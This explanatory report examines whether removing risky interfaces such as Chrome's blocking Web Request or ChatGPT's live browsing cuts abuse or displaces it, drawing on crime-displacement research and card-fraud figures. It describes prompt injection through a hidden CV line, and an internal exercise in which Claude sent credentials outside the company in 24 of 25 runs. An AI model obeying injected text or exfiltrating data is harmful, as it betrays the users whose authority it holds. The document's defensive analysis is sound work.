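# Removing risky interfaces from a platform: does abuse fall or move, and what this means for restricting AI tools and API access

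## Platforms, interfaces and the kinds of abuse that removal is meant to stop

A software platform is a system that other people's programs run on or work through, such as a web browser that accepts add-ons, a phone that runs apps, or a chatbot that can search the web and read its user's email. The platform's interfaces determine what those programs can do. An interface is a defined way for a program, a user or an AI model to make a system do something, such as open a file, read a web page or send a message. Attackers need interfaces as much as honest developers do, and when one is repeatedly used in attacks, the platform's owner may remove it.

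Google made such a decision about Chrome's Web Request interface, which for years let extensions (small programs that users add to the browser) intercept network traffic. Chrome passed the extension all the data in each request, and the extension could allow, block or change the request. Ad blockers relied on this, and so did many malicious extensions, according to the Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019), which gave Google's reasons for a change. Google later withdrew the blocking form of the interface from most extensions under Manifest V3, the current rule set for Chrome extensions.

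OpenAI announced a similar restriction for ChatGPT in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, switches off live web browsing, so ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting is meant to prevent exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. An attacker who gained influence over the chatbot could otherwise do this through its browsing.

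Both companies gave up something useful to stop abuse. Abuse may have fallen as a result, or attackers may carry on through the interfaces that remain. The second outcome is called displacement, in which abuse continues by another route, on another platform or against another target after one route closes.

### What extensions and AI models can do

The developer of a Chrome extension lists the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Each permission lets the extension use a particular interface, or use it on particular websites. Google's *Declare permissions* distinguishes between permissions for named browser functions, such as storage, and host permissions, which cover websites, from a single address to the whole web. With host permissions, an extension can read the titles and addresses of open tabs and insert its own code into pages. If it also has the matching function permission,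 it can read cookies or watch network requests. Users grant most permissions when they install the extension, and optional ones later, while it runs.

Chrome warns users about the more powerful permissions. Google's *Permissions list* gives the warning "Block content on any page" for the interface that replaced blocking Web Request, and "Read and change all your data on all websites" for the interface for debugging pages. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* tells users that a warning means an app can be dangerous, not that it is. Users may not be able to tell a harmful extension from a safe one by its warning, because an ad blocker and a password thief may ask for the same access.

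An AI model on its own produces only text. To do anything else, such as search, send email, run code or use a browser, it needs tools, which are functions it can call. Many AI products describe their tools in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose specification gives database queries and calculations as examples. The July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts. The developer of an ordinary extension decides in advance what the code will do and when, whereas a model chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on what it has just read.

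A connector links an AI system to an outside service, often through MCP. Anthropic's guide for users of its model Claude gives a calendar, a document store and an issue tracker as examples, and Claude can both look things up in them and take actions there. Anthropic explains elsewhere that Claude inherits the user's permissions in the connected service, so it can't open a file that the user can't open. This limit still allows broad access, since most people can open all of their own mail. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools.

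### Four ways to restrict an interface

Strictly, removing an interface means taking it away from everyone on the platform. People often use the word for milder measures too, and neither of the opening examples quite meets the strict definition.

Chrome's change combines two other kinds of restriction, keeping an interface for vetted users and narrowing what extensions can do for everyone else. According to Google's *Replace blocking web request listeners*, blocking Web Request remains available to extensions that an organisation's administrators install by policy. Google's stated reason was that businesses and schools tie their own software closely into the browser and employ people who understand the set-up. Under the replacement for everyone else, Declarative Net Request, an extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance ("block anything from this address") and Chrome applies them.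 The extension no longer has to see the user's traffic to block an advertisement, though one with the right permissions can still observe requests.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode similarly limits browsing to stored pages instead of the live web. It also switches off some features, including agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online. It applies only to accounts that turn it on, and OpenAI says that most users do not need it. Narrowing can also be as simple as letting a program read but not write. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's engineers can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live records.

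The remaining option is to keep the interface intact and ask the user to approve each use. MCP's specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. Claude's users can set each of a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", the last of which removes the tool for that user only. Approval preserves every feature, but it depends on people paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its engineers concluded that people look less carefully the more prompts they get. The percentage doesn't prove this on its own, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Still, a check that nearly always ends in approval is a weak defence against the rare request that should be refused.

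Google considered offering the safer interface in Chrome alongside the old one and letting developers choose. It rejected the idea because, in its experience, the vast majority of extension developers chose capability over security. If that is right, an optional restriction will mainly protect people who were careful to begin with.

### Three kinds of abuse

The evidence on restrictions comes from situations that differ greatly in who intends harm and whose authority they use, so a result from one may not carry over to another.

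In the simplest case, the add-on itself is malicious. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* documents a recent example in which attackers copied a legitimate extension that puts an AI chat window beside the page, and added hidden code that stole users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The malicious extensions relied on a broad permission to read website content. SecurityWeek reported that they also asked users to agree to the collection of "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", but took complete conversations instead. Although the attackers wanted AI chats, this was an ordinary extension attack, because the developer was the attacker and the users had installed the program and granted its permissions themselves.

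In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI system will read, hoping that the system will follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter and the company that built the system are honest, and the candidate can only send in a document. The attack can work because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including the hidden line.

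Some customers also misuse the system on purpose. Anthropic lists user misuse, including carelessness, as one of three risks from agents. The other two are outside attackers and misbehaviour by the model itself, where an agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Such misbehaviour has no human abuser behind it, so evidence about attackers moving elsewhere does not apply to it directly, although removing a tool limits the damage whether a person or the model causes it.

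It is sometimes hard to tell from inside the system whether a user is malicious or has been tricked by an attacker. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send credentials outside the company. The colleague ran it, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request did come from the user, but the user had no bad intent and the attacker was someone else.

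Removing an interface may hold back some abusers much more than others, because they differ in how freely they can choose an alternative. A malicious developer can rewrite an extension around a different interface and resubmit it. A customer who wants to misuse a model can take the same request to another company's model. Someone who hides text in a CV, however, can use only the tools that the recruiter's system already has.

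### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The case for restricting interfaces is much older than browsers or chatbots. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed eight design principles for keeping people and programs away from data they should not have. One was least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper gives the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example. An airline system described elsewhere in the paper also illustrates the principle. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for a flight. Reservation agents can do their job without printing the list, and the airline may withhold that power from them so that a police request for the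 list goes to the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege mainly limits damage. Fewer programs hold any given power, so fewer need checking when someone misuses it, but mistakes and attacks still happen. The principle also gives a test for removing an interface. If legitimate programs never needed the interface, removing it does little harm. If they did need it, the platform has to leave them a permitted channel, meaning an interface that stays allowed because real work depends on it, and the attacker may be able to use that channel too.

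A program can do harm on someone else's behalf even when there is a good reason for each of its privileges. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run, was allowed to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

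The compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using. A caretaker with a master key can make the same mistake. A tenant who has no key to flat 12 asks him to fetch a suitcase from it, and he does, although the flat belongs to someone else. Hardy's remedy was to make users hand over a "capability", a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that nobody could direct the compiler to a file they had no right to change. Piecemeal rules about which files a program could open worked less well, because each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

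An AI assistant with connectors is in the compiler's position, because it holds its user's authority over mail and documents and also reads text written by strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model. He advises them to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

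*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the principle of least privilege to the same problem. An agent that has to summarise an email doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete one. If it has those tools while it reads a message from an attacker, the only safeguard is the model's refusal to use them.

### What to measure

A platform owner who restricts an interface can measure how much abuse occurs through that interface, how much abuse occurs in total, and what legitimate users lose because of the change.

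The first is the easiest to count, and Google relied on it in 2019 when it reported that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used Web Request. That is a good reason to examine the interface closely, but it is unclear how many of those extensions needed it, and Google gave no matching figure for honest extensions, which also used it widely. The same count can't be used to judge whether a removal worked, because abuse through a completely removed interface is always zero. Suppose there are 100 malicious extensions, 42 of them use the interface, and the platform removes it completely. There will be 58 malicious extensions left if all 42 developers give up, but still 100 if they all switch to something else.

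Only total abuse shows whether abuse has fallen or moved, but it is harder to interpret because it changes for many reasons at once. *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users* (Cronin, 2019) reported that the rate of malicious installations had fallen by 89% since early 2018, before Google had withdrawn blocking Web Request. Cronin, writing for Google, credited other measures, including changes to the review process, two-step verification for developers and limits on installing extensions from outside websites. Google had also increased its number of reviewers by more than 400% over the previous year. A fall in abuse after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the removal worked, unless one can account for everything else the platform did in those months. Platforms also can't count abuse they don't detect.

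Losses to legitimate users are easy to leave out because these users were never part of the problem. Developers of Chrome extensions had to rewrite them around the new rules, and some functions had no direct replacement at first. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, search results in this mode may be stale or missing, and ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis. Iyer and Babu measure this kind of loss with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks requiring authorisation that failed in their tests because the agent never got a tool it legitimately needed and could have received permission to use.

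## When closing one route stops the harm and when it only moves it

A platform owner can use a count of total abuse to see whether attackers have moved elsewhere, but only after removing an interface. To judge a removal beforehand, the owner has to work out which other ways of causing the same harm would stay open and how hard they would be for an attacker to use.

### Routes and hitting sets

Few harms depend on a single interface. Someone who wants to steal private data has to reach the data and then get it out, and a platform may offer several ways to do each. A route is a set of interfaces that together are enough to cause a given harm. An attacker using a route needs every interface in it, so removing any one closes that route but leaves open those that don't include it.

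Take an invented AI assistant that can read its user's mail, open the user's files, browse the live web and send mail. Its maker has already blocked browsing while a file is open. Private data can then reach an outsider by three routes:

- reading mail and browsing the web
- reading mail and sending mail
- opening files and sending mail

Removing any one of the assistant's abilities doesn't prevent the leak. If it can't browse, it can still send data out by mail. If it can't send mail, it can still leak private messages through the browser. If it can't read mail, it can still send out files.

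Removing two features can be enough if they are the right ones. Removing browsing and sending stops private data from getting out, and removing mail reading and file access leaves no private data to steal. Removing mail reading and sending also works. But if the maker removes browsing and file access, the user loses two features and the assistant can still read a private message and mail it to a stranger.

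A platform makes the harm impossible only if it removes at least one interface from every route. Mathematicians call such a set of interfaces a hitting set. If the routes are R₁ to Rₙ and the platform removes the set X, then X ∩ Rᵢ must be non-empty for every i.

Security researchers reached the same rule by studying attacks on computer networks. An attack graph maps every sequence of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing call a set of attacks "critical" if every path to the goal uses at least one of them, so blocking the whole set keeps the intruder from the goal. Finding the smallest critical set is equivalent to finding the smallest hitting set, which is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case.

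A practical shortcut is to keep removing whichever attack appears in the most remaining routes until no routes are left. This may remove more attacks than necessary, but Jha and colleagues show that if no attack belongs to more than d routes, the shortcut removes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the smallest possible number. In the invented assistant, no interface belongs to more than two routes, so the limit is 1.5 times. The shortcut actually removes two interfaces there, the fewest possible.

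Removing the smallest set of interfaces may still be the wrong choice, because some interfaces matter more to honest users than others. An assistant that can neither browse nor send might suit someone who wants summaries, but it is useless to someone who bought it to answer mail, which requires both reading and sending. The maker has to allow both interfaces for this customer, and together they form a complete route for abuse. The maker can't close that route and keep the product, but it can make the route harder to use, for instance by limiting who may receive mail or by asking for approval.

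A hitting set also protects only against listed routes. The algorithm in the 2002 paper finds every attack possible in the network model it receives. If the analyst leaves an interface out of that model, the graph will lack every route that uses it, and the "critical" set may leave one of those routes open.

### What the next route costs

A removal can reduce abuse without blocking every route, because the routes left open may require so much skill, time or money that few people use them.

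Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 people would consider abusing a platform. What they stand to gain varies evenly from 0 to 100, and each of them acts only if the gain exceeds the cost. The cheapest route costs 20, so 800 act. The platform then removes an interface on which this route depends. The result depends on the cost of the next cheapest route:

| | Before removal | Next route costs 50 | Next route costs 22 |
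|---|---|---|---|
| People who act | 800 | 500 | 780 |
| Fall in total abuse | – | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Fall in use of the removed interface | – | 100% | 100% |
| Displacement rate | – | 62.5% | 97.5% |

The displacement rate is the share of abusers on the closed route who continue by another. It is 62.5% if 500 of 800 continue and 97.5% if 780 do. When gains are spread evenly, as they are here, the rate equals (100 − new cost) ÷ (100 − old cost). If the next route costs 100 or more, nobody continues and the rate is zero, the same result as removing a hitting set.

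An interface's popularity among attackers is therefore a poor guide to the value of removing it, because they may favour it only for being slightly more convenient than the alternative. Similarly, the benefit of restricting Office macros (small programs stored inside documents) depends on how hard it is to get a victim to open something else.

The people who give up had the least to gain. In the better of the two cases, the 300 who stop would have gained 35 each on average, while the 500 who carry on gain 75. If victims lose in proportion to what abusers gain, the removal cuts the number of abusers by 37.5% but the harm by only about 22%.

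This model leaves out several things that could change the result. Attackers learn, and they share what they learn. If practice lowers the cost of the second route from 50 to 30, 700 people will act and the displacement rate will rise to 87.5%, so a platform that measured abuse only in the first month would underestimate displacement. New routes also appear as platforms add interfaces.

The model also uses the same harm per person for every route. If the second route does twice as much harm per person, the 500 who move to it do more harm than the original 800 did. If it does half as much, even a displacement rate of 97.5% leaves victims much better off.

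### What happened when police and shops made crime harder

The claim that attackers always find another way implies a displacement rate near 100%, whatever the platform removes. Criminologists have tested a similar claim about situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting, for instance by tightening security at cash machines. Critics objected that offenders would go somewhere else.

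Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of such projects. Of the more than 200 they started with, 102 included a check for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among places or targets the project did not cover. Many included several checks, for example for movement to other streets and for a switch to other offences, giving 574 checks in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

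Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to *Appendix A* of an American guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. This is weaker than showing that the same burglars moved to the next street, because burglaries there might rise for unrelated reasons. The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of movement, which differs from the displacement rate defined above. Both removals in the invented example would count toward that share, although one cut abuse by more than a third and the other hardly at all.

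The review's best evidence on how much crime is displaced comes from 13 studies with enough data to compare crime in the protected area with crime nearby. When crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

Offenders may have moved further away than the researchers looked. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of projects covering medium-sized and large areas, found 43 studies that had measured displacement on this scale, and it was not common in those either.

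Most of this research is about crime moving from place to place, but a developer who loses an interface is more likely to continue the same abuse by a different method. Criminologists call this tactical displacement and have far less evidence on it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the 2009 results by type. Researchers checked for movement to other places 272 times but for a change of tactics only 49 times, and they found tactical displacement in 11 of those 49 checks (22%). That is too few to give a confident estimate for burglary, and the evidence is weaker still for software.

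*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a more recent review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some. CREST counted studies, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that displacement has doubled since 2009. A study that looked for four kinds of displacement and found one would count as one full case in CREST's total, but as one positive check out of four in the older count. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, though it warns that many studies in this field are not robust.

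One of CREST's cases looks much like abuse of a permitted channel. After the port of Rotterdam introduced new security measures, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. Some gave organised criminals access cards or information, and others bypassed checks for them. A port can keep outsiders away from its containers, but it still needs staff who have access to them.

Many offenders give up because the alternative isn't worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. Offenders also tend to stick to methods they know, and even determined ones need time to learn new ones. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no evidence that the fraudsters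 had switched to them.

These findings show that displacement doesn't always happen, but they are less reassuring about people who attack software platforms. The centre expects displacement to be most likely among career criminals, among people who offend for money, and where there are similar opportunities close by. Someone who makes a living from malicious extensions meets the first two conditions, and the same developer documentation may describe another interface they could use, which would meet the third. Researchers also miss some displacement when offenders turn to crimes that victims seldom report or that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

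### Chip cards and the growth of remote fraud

Payment cards are a closer test than shoplifting, because card fraudsters want money and have other ways to get it. British banks introduced chip and PIN in the mid-2000s, and it became mandatory in 2005. The chip was harder to copy than the magnetic stripe, which made counterfeit cards less useful, and the PIN protected stolen cards. Neither protected card-not-present purchases, which are made by internet, phone or post, because a fraudster needs only the card's details to make them.

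The table uses industry figures taken from Electronic Payments International for 2004 to 2008, PYMNTS for 2010, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for the last two rows. Amounts are in millions of pounds and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card-not-present | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 | 504.8 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 | 427.0 |
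| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 609.9 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 | 365.4 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 | 618.1 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Chip and PIN targeted fraud using counterfeit cards, lost or stolen cards, and cards intercepted in the post. Between 2004 and 2006, combined losses from these three types of fraud fell by £134.5 million, while card-not-present losses rose by £61.9 million. Even if displaced fraudsters caused the entire increase, it offset less than half of the fall.

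Two years later the result looked much worse, partly because counterfeiting had come back. Banks had left magnetic stripes on British cards, and criminals copied them for use in countries that had not yet adopted chips. The chip had closed the route through British shops but left the route through foreign shops open. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, dates the lasting decline in counterfeiting to 2009. The industry attributes that decline to the spread of chip terminals abroad. By 2025 counterfeit losses were 97% below their 2008 peak.

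Card-not-present losses more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. The rise was over twice the net fall in the three kinds of fraud that chip and PIN was meant to stop, so displacement can hardly explain all of it. Online shopping was also growing quickly. From 2001 to 2008, online spending grew by 524% and card-not-present losses by 243%. With so many more purchases to exploit, some of this fraud would have happened even without chip cards.

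Over the next two years, fraud appeared to fall rather than move. Between 2008 and 2010, counterfeit losses fell by £122.2 million and card-not-present losses by £101.5 million. The banks credited a new check that asked online shoppers for a password, which suggests that they had begun to close the second route too. But Light Blue Touchpaper notes that the industry's figures left out losses that banks refused to refund, and that some banks had changed their terms to make customers liable for purchases approved with the password. Part of the apparent fall may therefore have been a transfer of losses from banks to their customers.

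The United States moved to chip cards about a decade after Britain, and the early figures there look like displacement. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Half of the in-person fall was in counterfeit fraud, which dropped from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. Total card fraud rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, but people also spent more by card, and the loss per $10,000 of payments barely changed, from $13.55 to $13.45. The report says only that the fall in in-person fraud occurred "alongside" the rise in remote fraud.

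In 2016 only 26.4% of in-person payments by value used chips, and later figures suggest that the old route stayed open for years. According to Fumiko Hayashi's February 2026 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the rate of counterfeit debit card fraud fell from 2015 to 2021 on smaller networks such as Star and Pulse, but not on the type of network run by Visa and Mastercard. In 2023 it was still about 8 cents per $100 of in-person payments on the Visa and Mastercard type, compared with 2.2 cents on the others. The US increase in remote fraud is a poor measure of what happens when a platform actually closes a route, because counterfeiters had not been forced off the largest networks.

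British banks have since added more checks to online payments, including one-time passcodes. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into giving these codes away. Criminals also persuade victims to send them money, which requires no stolen card. Losses from this kind of fraud rose by 37% between 2020 and 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from payments the account holder never authorised fell by 10%. The figures can't show whether the same criminals committed both kinds of fraud.

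The checks still seem to have made card fraud less profitable. The average amount stolen per card-not-present case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and total card fraud fell by about a third relative to spending. But criminals made up for the smaller sums by attacking more cards. Card-not-present cases rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, so the total stolen this way hardly changed.

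## What Manifest V3 took away from Chrome extensions, and what it left

Manifest V3 changed several parts of Chrome's extension system at once. Some changes make it harder for developers to hide code from Google's reviewers, one limits how extensions can interfere with web traffic, and another mainly saves memory. None of them stops an extension from reading pages that its user has allowed it to read.

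### Code hidden from reviewers

Under Manifest V2, the previous rule set, an extension could download code from its developer's server after installation and run it. Google's reviewers checked only the package the developer submitted, and the developer could change the downloaded code at any time. When Google announced the launch of Manifest V3 on the Chromium Blog in December 2020, it explained that attackers used this remotely hosted code to get around its malware detection. Microsoft's *Migrate your extension from Manifest V2 to V3* gives a similar reason for banning remotely hosted code in the Edge browser.

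Manifest V3 requires extensions to include all their logic in the package. According to Google's *Improve extension security*, this includes common software libraries that developers used to load from a public server. There are a few exceptions, such as extensions that let users run their own scripts on web pages.

A program can also build text while it runs and execute it as code, so a reviewer who reads the package may not see what the program will do. Manifest V2 blocked this by default, as Google's *Content Security Policy (CSP)* explains, but developers could turn it back on. Manifest V3 allows it only in a sandbox, an isolated frame within the extension. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes the purpose as keeping all executable code in a form reviewers can inspect.

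Chrome enforces both bans through the extension's content security policy, a list of the sources from which its own pages may run scripts. Developers could previously add outside servers to this list. *Work-in-Progress* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) reports that Manifest V3 accepts only the extension's own package, the developer's own computer or no source at all. Chrome automatically blocks scripts from any other source, whereas a store rule works only if a reviewer notices a violation.

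In October 2018, before Manifest V3 took effect, Google banned obfuscated code, which developers have deliberately made hard to read, from the Chrome Web Store. More than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it was blocking contained such code, according to Google's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018). The ban also covered Manifest V2 extensions, so any abuse it prevented can't be attributed to Manifest V3.

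### Network rules and background pages

Google replaced the blocking version of the Web Request API with the Declarative Net Request API because malicious extensions could use their access to a user's traffic to steal passwords and personal data. Google's *Overview of Manifest V3* notes that some functions, such as redirecting requests, may still require broad access to websites.

The change also made extensions less flexible. They can no longer run their own code on each request to decide what to do with it, and can use only the types of rule that Chrome offers. Google's *Manifest V3* calls the new interface a safer alternative "for many use cases", which implies that it doesn't cover all of them.

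The limit on the number of rules was also a problem at first. Koldaev's *Manifest V3* (January 2019) reported ad-blocker developers' concern that 30,000 rules were too few to reproduce what their extensions already did. Google raised the limit several times. By May 2024 an extension could include up to 330,000 rules in its package and add another 30,000 while running, according to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024).

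Under Manifest V2, an extension could keep a hidden background page running for as long as the browser was open. Manifest V3 replaced that page with a service worker, mainly to improve performance. The worker starts when something relevant happens, such as the user opening a tab, and stops when idle. Seetharam and colleagues say this makes it harder for malware to stay active. The obstacle is probably small for an extension that steals data from web pages, because Chrome can wake the service worker each time the user opens a page.

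### What useful extensions still needed

Manifest V3 still lets extensions read and change web pages, which many of them need to be useful. A password manager has to find the login form and fill it in, and a malicious extension with the same access can read what the user types there. Since October 2018, Chrome has let users limit an extension to chosen sites or require a click before it can read a page, but users can still give it access to every site. Ad blockers and accessibility tools would be impractical if users had to approve each new site.

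Manifest V3 also kept the non-blocking form of Web Request, which lets extensions watch requests but not hold them up. Watching is enough for a thief who only wants to know which sites someone visits.

Manifest V3 still lets an extension carry files that web pages can load, such as images for a button it adds to the page. Pantelaios and Kapravelos demonstrated that abuse could continue through these files. The new network rules also leave room for abuse because they can redirect traffic as well as block it, and Seetharam and colleagues found attackers using the new system for malicious redirection.

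Developers can still update extensions after installation, which they need to do to fix faults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2019), a digital rights group, described how attackers bought or hijacked popular extensions and then used updates to steal browsing histories. The ban on remotely hosted code means that a malicious update now has to go through the store, where Google has a chance to catch it. Google approves some updates within minutes, but only if they change an extension's list of network rules in ways it considers safe.

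### Nearly eight years from announcement to removal

Google announced Manifest V3 in October 2018 and planned to introduce it in 2019. The later dates in this table come mostly from Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google announces Manifest V3 |
| October 2019 | Developers get a first test version |
| January 2021 | Chrome Web Store opens to Manifest V3 extensions |
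| January 2022 | Store stops accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions |
| December 2022 | Google pauses the planned switch-off |
| June 2024 | Warnings to users begin in test versions of Chrome |
| October 2024 | Google starts disabling Manifest V2 extensions in the standard version |
| July 2025 | Users can no longer turn them back on |
| August 2026 | Google removes the last of them from the store |

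Manifest V2 was originally due to stop working in January 2023. *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* (Li) explains that Google paused the switch-off to deal with developers' complaints. Google used the time to restore functions that service workers lacked, such as playing audio, and to give ad blockers more rules. Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that less than 5% of extensions had switched to Manifest V3 before the pause, and that about 3,100 switched and then went back. By May 2024, according to Google, over 85% of actively maintained extensions had switched.

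Chrome therefore supported both sets of rules for about four and a half years. The effect on abuse is hard to measure because the old interfaces did not disappear on a single date. Attackers, like everyone else, also had those years to adapt.

Mozilla introduced Manifest V3 in Firefox in January 2023 but kept Manifest V2 as well. Its *Manifest v3 in Firefox* explains that Chrome and related browsers have so many users that Manifest V3 would become the standard anyway. After talking to developers of content blockers, Mozilla also decided to support both Declarative Net Request and blocking Web Request, the arrangement that Google had rejected for Chrome. In early 2025 Mozilla confirmed that it would continue to support both, saying this gave developers and users more choice.

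### The argument over who would be hurt

Google argued that Manifest V3 would improve privacy, security and performance. The privacy argument is convincing for honest extensions. An ad blocker without access to its user's emails can't leak them, and someone who hijacks it gains less than before. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege supports the change for the same reason.

It is less clear that the change would stop malicious developers, who can ask for more access than they need. In 2019 the researcher Sam Jadali reported that a group of extensions had leaked the browsing histories of more than four million people, along with the contents of some pages, including tax returns and medical records. Google told reporters that its planned changes would "mitigate or prevent this behavior". EFF replied that extensions would still be able to see the same addresses and pages, and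 that only the ban on remotely hosted code would help much against such abuse. EFF had a stake in the dispute, since Jadali was its client and it develops its own tracker blocker.

A Firefox manager made much the same point in 2020, saying that malicious add-ons were mostly meant to collect data, which they could still do with the non-blocking form of Web Request (quoted in EFF, 2021).

EFF was right that extensions could still read private data and send it out under Manifest V3, though the ban on hidden code can make this riskier for attackers. Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that 154 of 517 known malicious extensions still worked after automatic conversion to Manifest V3.

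EFF wanted Google to ban remotely hosted code, enforce its existing store rules and let developers keep using the blocking version of the Web Request API. Its 2021 complaint that Chrome had not promised more thorough reviews was unfair, because Google had announced in 2018 that it would run extra checks on extensions with powerful permissions. Cronin reported in 2019 that Google was blocking about 1,800 malicious uploads a month, but argued that reviewers could not catch everything. Technical restrictions can also help reviewers, who do a better job when a ban on remotely hosted code puts all the code in the package.

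Google argued that the blocking version of the Web Request API slowed Chrome down, because Chrome had to pass data about every request to the extension and wait for an answer. In its longer critique, EFF (2021) objected that Google had published no evidence for this, and that ad blockers speed up browsing by keeping out ads. EFF also cited research from Princeton and the University of Chicago, which found that privacy extensions improved performance. Both sides could be right, because an ad blocker may save more time than it adds and still run faster with a better interface.

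Developers of protective extensions mostly worried about losing functions. Giorgio Maone, who wrote the script blocker NoScript, called Manifest V3 the worst change to extension interfaces he had seen in 16 years. Andrey Meshkov of the ad blocker AdGuard warned that some extensions would "literally cease to exist", but by late 2023 he was hopeful that ad blockers could adapt. A technical lead at eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, had fewer objections and praised the company's work with Google in 2020.

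Many critics suspected that Google, which makes much of its money from advertising, wanted to weaken ad blockers. Google denied it. Researchers can't easily establish Google's motives from outside, but they can measure whether ad blockers became less effective.

### Testing the ad blockers

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of four ad blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, whose V3 version is called uBlock Origin Lite. The study ran ten copies of Chrome side by side. Eight had one version of one blocker each, one had all four V3 versions, and one had no blocker, to measure how many ads and trackers each site normally loaded.

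The browsers visited the home pages of 114 websites with ads, accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled through it. The researchers repeated this ten times, starting in late November 2024, and averaged the results. They counted ads with a tool that detects ad slots, and counted trackers by comparing each page's network requests with a database of known trackers. In a check of 100 visits, the tool's ad count closely matched a manual count.

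As a group, the old and new versions of the ad blockers showed no statistically significant difference. Their averages differed by only 0.04 advertisements and 1.62 trackers per site. Stands was the only blocker whose two versions differed significantly, with the new one blocking 26.1 trackers per site and the old one 20.0. Two further samples of 191 and 185 websites gave similar results, as did a smaller test of uBlock in Firefox. Early Manifest V3 versions of AdGuard and uBlock also performed about as well as later ones. The new versions did leave more empty boxes where advertisements had been.

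These results count strongly against the prediction that Manifest V3 would cripple mainstream ad blockers, but they don't show that the old and new versions are equally good. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly five trackers and 0.8 advertisements per site. The blockers typically stopped between 17 and 34 trackers and a little over two advertisements, so the test could have missed a modest loss. The researchers also treated visits with the old and new versions as independent, although both versions were tested on the same sites. Comparing the versions site by site would probably have been more precise.

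The researchers also left out some of their initial 195 websites, including those that try to prevent ad blocking. EFF's main worry was that blockers would be unable to keep up as advertisers found new ways around them, and this would be most likely to show on sites that try to prevent blocking. The test used default settings and a European internet address, and covered only home pages.

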